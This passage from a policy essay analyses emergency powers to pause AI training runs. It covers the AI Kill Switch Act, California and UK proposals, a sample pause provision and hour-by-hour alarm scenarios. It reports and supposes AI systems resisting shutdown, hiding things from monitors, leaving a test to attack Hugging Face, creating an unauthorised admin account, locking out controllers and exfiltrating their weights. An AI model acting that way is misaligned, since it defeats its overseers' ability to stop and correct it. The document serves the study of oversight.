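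Compensating developers spreads the cost of mistaken pauses. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing a million chips costs $2 million an hour. Officials will hesitate to order even a justified pause if the money comes from the overseer's own budget, but will hardly notice the expense if taxpayers cover it. A fund that all the large developers pay into is a reasonable compromise, and it could also encourage early reporting. Britain compensates poultry farmers for healthy birds that it culls during outbreaks of avian flu, but not for birds that are already sick, so farmers gain by reporting early. A compute fund could likewise refuse to compensate a developer that failed to report a warning promptly.

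### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July. It would require the biggest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

| Part | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing |
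| Who may act | The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Permitted actions | Any proportionate action, including stopping the model's output, cutting off users or shutting it down |
| Duration | No limit |
| Notice | The company tells users where practicable, and the Secretary reports to Congress, with no fixed deadline |
| Review | The company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
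| Penalty for misuse | None for officials |
| Compensation | None |

The two officials the Secretary consults have no vote, and the president can dismiss all three at will. The company's petition goes to the same Secretary who issued the order, and does not suspend it. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the petition as denied. The order then continues unless the Secretary or a court ends it, whereas under FISA silence ends the emergency power.

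The drafting is otherwise better than critics acknowledge. The company must preserve the weights and records, which keeps the order reversible and helps investigators. It must confirm compliance, and officials must verify this by audit or inspection. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving its users to an earlier version, and weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

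It is doubtful that the bill could stop the training of an unreleased model. It covers companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. If lawyers count a company's older products as the same technology, the bill would cover a large lab because of what it already sells, but not a rich start-up with no product.

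The trigger creates a harder problem because it can miss a dangerous capability that emerges during training. A covered incident means that the system has resisted a shutdown, hidden something from its monitors, pursued a goal nobody intended, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Some of these could happen during training, but a model could also become good at designing pathogens without doing any of them.

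The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that this excludes the scenarios that prompted the bill, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an official with hours to act would not want to rely on that argument.

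The bill's list of shutdown actions does not mention training. An order to stop the model's output would halt reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce text during it, but not the earlier stage in which the model learns from a fixed body of data. The Secretary could argue that "shut down such technology" covers both stages. The bill also lets the Secretary revise which companies and systems it covers, but not what counts as an incident, so new rules could bring more training runs under the law without adding grounds to stop one.

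The fines would do little to deter a defiant developer. They can reach $20 million a day, but only after notice and a hearing. The million-chip run uses $48 million of computing a day at the price assumed above, so a developer with 35 hours left could finish the model and pay the fine as a modest cost overrun.

These objections partly fault the bill for not doing something its sponsors never promised. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the bill as a response to deployed models that go rogue or have weak safeguards. Its supporters point out that no current law makes developers keep a working off-switch, and that in June the government had to stretch an export law to get a model withdrawn. They also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. The bill would give officials a proper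 legal power for some emergencies, but it isn't clear that the jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been one, because nobody alleged that the model had pursued its own goals or hidden anything. A Secretary acting on similar evidence might have to stretch this law too.

CyberScoop's broader objection is that a mandatory kill switch is a back door, which attackers would look for and foreign customers would fear. The comparison with the Clipper chip goes too far, because the developer would hold the switch and the government would only order its use. But attackers could still steal the developer's credentials, and foreign customers have good reason to be afraid, since the June order cut them off. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen dismiss as science fiction a scenario in which an AI changes its servers'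 passwords to lock out its controllers. The scenario is less far-fetched than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents had created an unauthorised administrator account that same month.

The official record of the bill, H.R. 9917, lists only the version introduced in July. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Feldgoise and colleagues note that it also has competitors, including a Senate bill. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes this whole group of proposals for leaving unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when officials may use it, though H.R. 9917 does specify who decides.

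### California and Britain

California's proposal extends further into training. In November 2026, a panel of four experts advised the state to require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would apply to work inside a lab, on models that may never be released.

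According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use its shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Requiring officials to ask first is a useful safeguard because it gives the company a chance to show that the alarm is false. The request needs a time limit, or the company can keep talking until the run ends. The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, but a developer with 35 hours left in a run could still finish it before the report is due.

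The legislature has not yet turned these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". The drafters will have to settle how long a shutdown order lasts and who can overturn it. They may also have to defend the law in court if it is used against a San Francisco company's training run in another state.

The British government considered and rejected a similar idea. After members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers, the Cabinet Office answered that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI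 researcher, told reporters he understood the decision, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, added that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) writes in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*.

The British argument is strong for models that run abroad. It is weaker for training, because a British power would work on any training run in Britain. Few frontier runs take place there, so the government would gain little from the power today. But having the law ready would have little downside, and passing one would take longer after a large data centre had opened.

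### A sample provision

The provision below covers training runs and internal evaluations. It assumes nine key-holders and a statute that requires data-centre operators to obey an order immediately.

1. A duty officer may order a pause after a specific reading, test result or staff report that the declared work does not explain. The developer first gets 30 minutes to explain it.
2. Three officers are on duty at any time, each appointed by a different body for a fixed term. Any of them can act alone.
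3. The operator saves a checkpoint, stops the named job and its agents, cuts their outside connections and keeps the logs. Nobody may delete the weights or copy them off the site. Systems that serve customers keep running.
4. The pause ends after 24 hours. Five key-holders can extend it to four days in total, and six to two weeks. After that, seven key-holders and a judge can extend it by up to 30 days at a time.
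5. Pauses that the key-holders have not approved may total at most 24 hours per developer in any 90 days, whichever officers order them, and each counts as at least 12 hours. After that, the next pause in the period needs three key-holders, the one after it four, and so on.
6. The order states the observation and the explanations the officer rejected. It goes immediately to the developer, the key-holders and a judge. The public learns of the pause within three days and gets the reasons within 30, with a note of anything withheld.
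7. The developer can ask the judge to lift the pause at any time. An extension lapses if the judge has not answered within three days. A technical panel reviews every order afterwards, even if it has expired.
8. An officer who knowingly misstates the evidence or hides a personal interest commits a crime. Any officer whom the panel finds to have acted without adequate evidence leaves the rota.
9. A fund financed by developers pays for the lost chip time if the panel finds no danger, unless the developer withheld relevant information.

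The fourth clause uses Ackerman's rising thresholds, but over days instead of months. The second clause deliberately makes a pause easy to order by letting any one of the three officers do it. If each officer has an independent 10% chance of being captured, there is a 27% chance that at least one would order an abusive pause, but only a 0.1% chance that all three would protect a favoured company by refusing to order one. The higher risk of an abusive pause is acceptable only because the fifth clause limits what a captured officer can do.

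### Three alarms, hour by hour

In the earlier example of the million-chip run, about 35 hours remain when a monitor appears to record unexplained outgoing traffic. An analyst spends two hours checking the monitor, and the developer gets its 30 minutes. In the bad-faith case, an officer has invented both the reading and the check to help a rival company. The times below are counted from the order.

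| Hour | True alarm | False alarm | Bad-faith order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An officer orders a pause | An officer orders a pause | The officer orders a pause |
| 0.5 | The run stops with 32 hours left | The run stops with 32 hours left | The run stops with 32 hours left |
| 6.5 | Engineers find the model sending parts of its weights to a rented server | Engineers trace the traffic to a new backup tool | The key-holders' representatives find no such traffic in the monitor's log |
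| 8 | Key-holders are reading the evidence | The officer ends the pause and the run restarts | The developer asks the judge to lift the pause |
| 11.5 | Five key-holders have extended the pause to hour 96 | The run continues | The judge is hearing both sides |
| 12 | Investigators look for copies of the weights | The run continues | The judge lifts the pause and the run restarts |
| 13 | The search continues | The run continues | A second officer, also captured, orders another pause |
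| 25 | The run remains paused | The run continues | The allowance runs out and the run restarts |

In the true alarm, the vote finishes more than 12 hours before the first pause would have expired. That schedule assumes the remedies for disclosure limits are in place, namely sealed logs, cleared representatives and an agreed evidence package. Without them, the vote would take until hour 37.5, which would be too late if the run had never been paused. With the pause, the run would restart at hour 24 and end at hour 56, so the key-holders could still stop it again with 18.5 hours to spare.

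Stopping the run doesn't retrieve what the model has already sent. The order binds the data centre's operator, but the rented server belongs to somebody else, perhaps abroad. Feldgoise and colleagues expect an escaped agent to require broader measures and more coordination. The pause prevents further copying and gives investigators the logs, but the search needs other legal powers.

The developer loses 7.5 hours to the false alarm, or about $15 million of chip time, which the fund pays back. The officer keeps the job, because the traffic was real and nobody could explain it at the time. The case would be harder if the engineers had found neither a danger nor an innocent cause by hour 24. Five key-holders would then have to sign based on an unexplained reading. If they refused, the run would restart, and the provision would have failed if the danger was real. A longer first pause would reduce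 that risk, but it would also give a dishonest officer more time to misuse.

The dishonest officers make the developer lose almost 24 hours of training, worth about $47 million. That is a serious loss if a rival is about to release a model, and the fund can pay for the chips but not for the lost lead. Without the fifth clause, though, the officers could order a new pause every morning. They also can't order dozens of one-hour pauses to make the developer keep restarting the run, because every pause uses up at least 12 hours of the allowance. The cap limits them to two pauses and about 1.1% of the developer's training time in any 90 days. To pause training any further, they would have to persuade three key-holders who have just read that the first reading was false.

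The cap also restrains honest officers who face a second real emergency at the same company within 90 days. They could still get a pause once three key-holders had signed, which might take an hour or two with people on call. That delay is tolerable when 35 hours are left.

Officials who have used up their pauses might also turn to another law, as the South African government did during the pandemic and the US Commerce Department did in June. The statute should therefore make this provision the only lawful way for the government to stop a run in an emergency. Such a clause helps the developer in court, but it can't guarantee that officials will obey it. FISA had one, and President Bush's surveillance programme still bypassed the FISA court for years.
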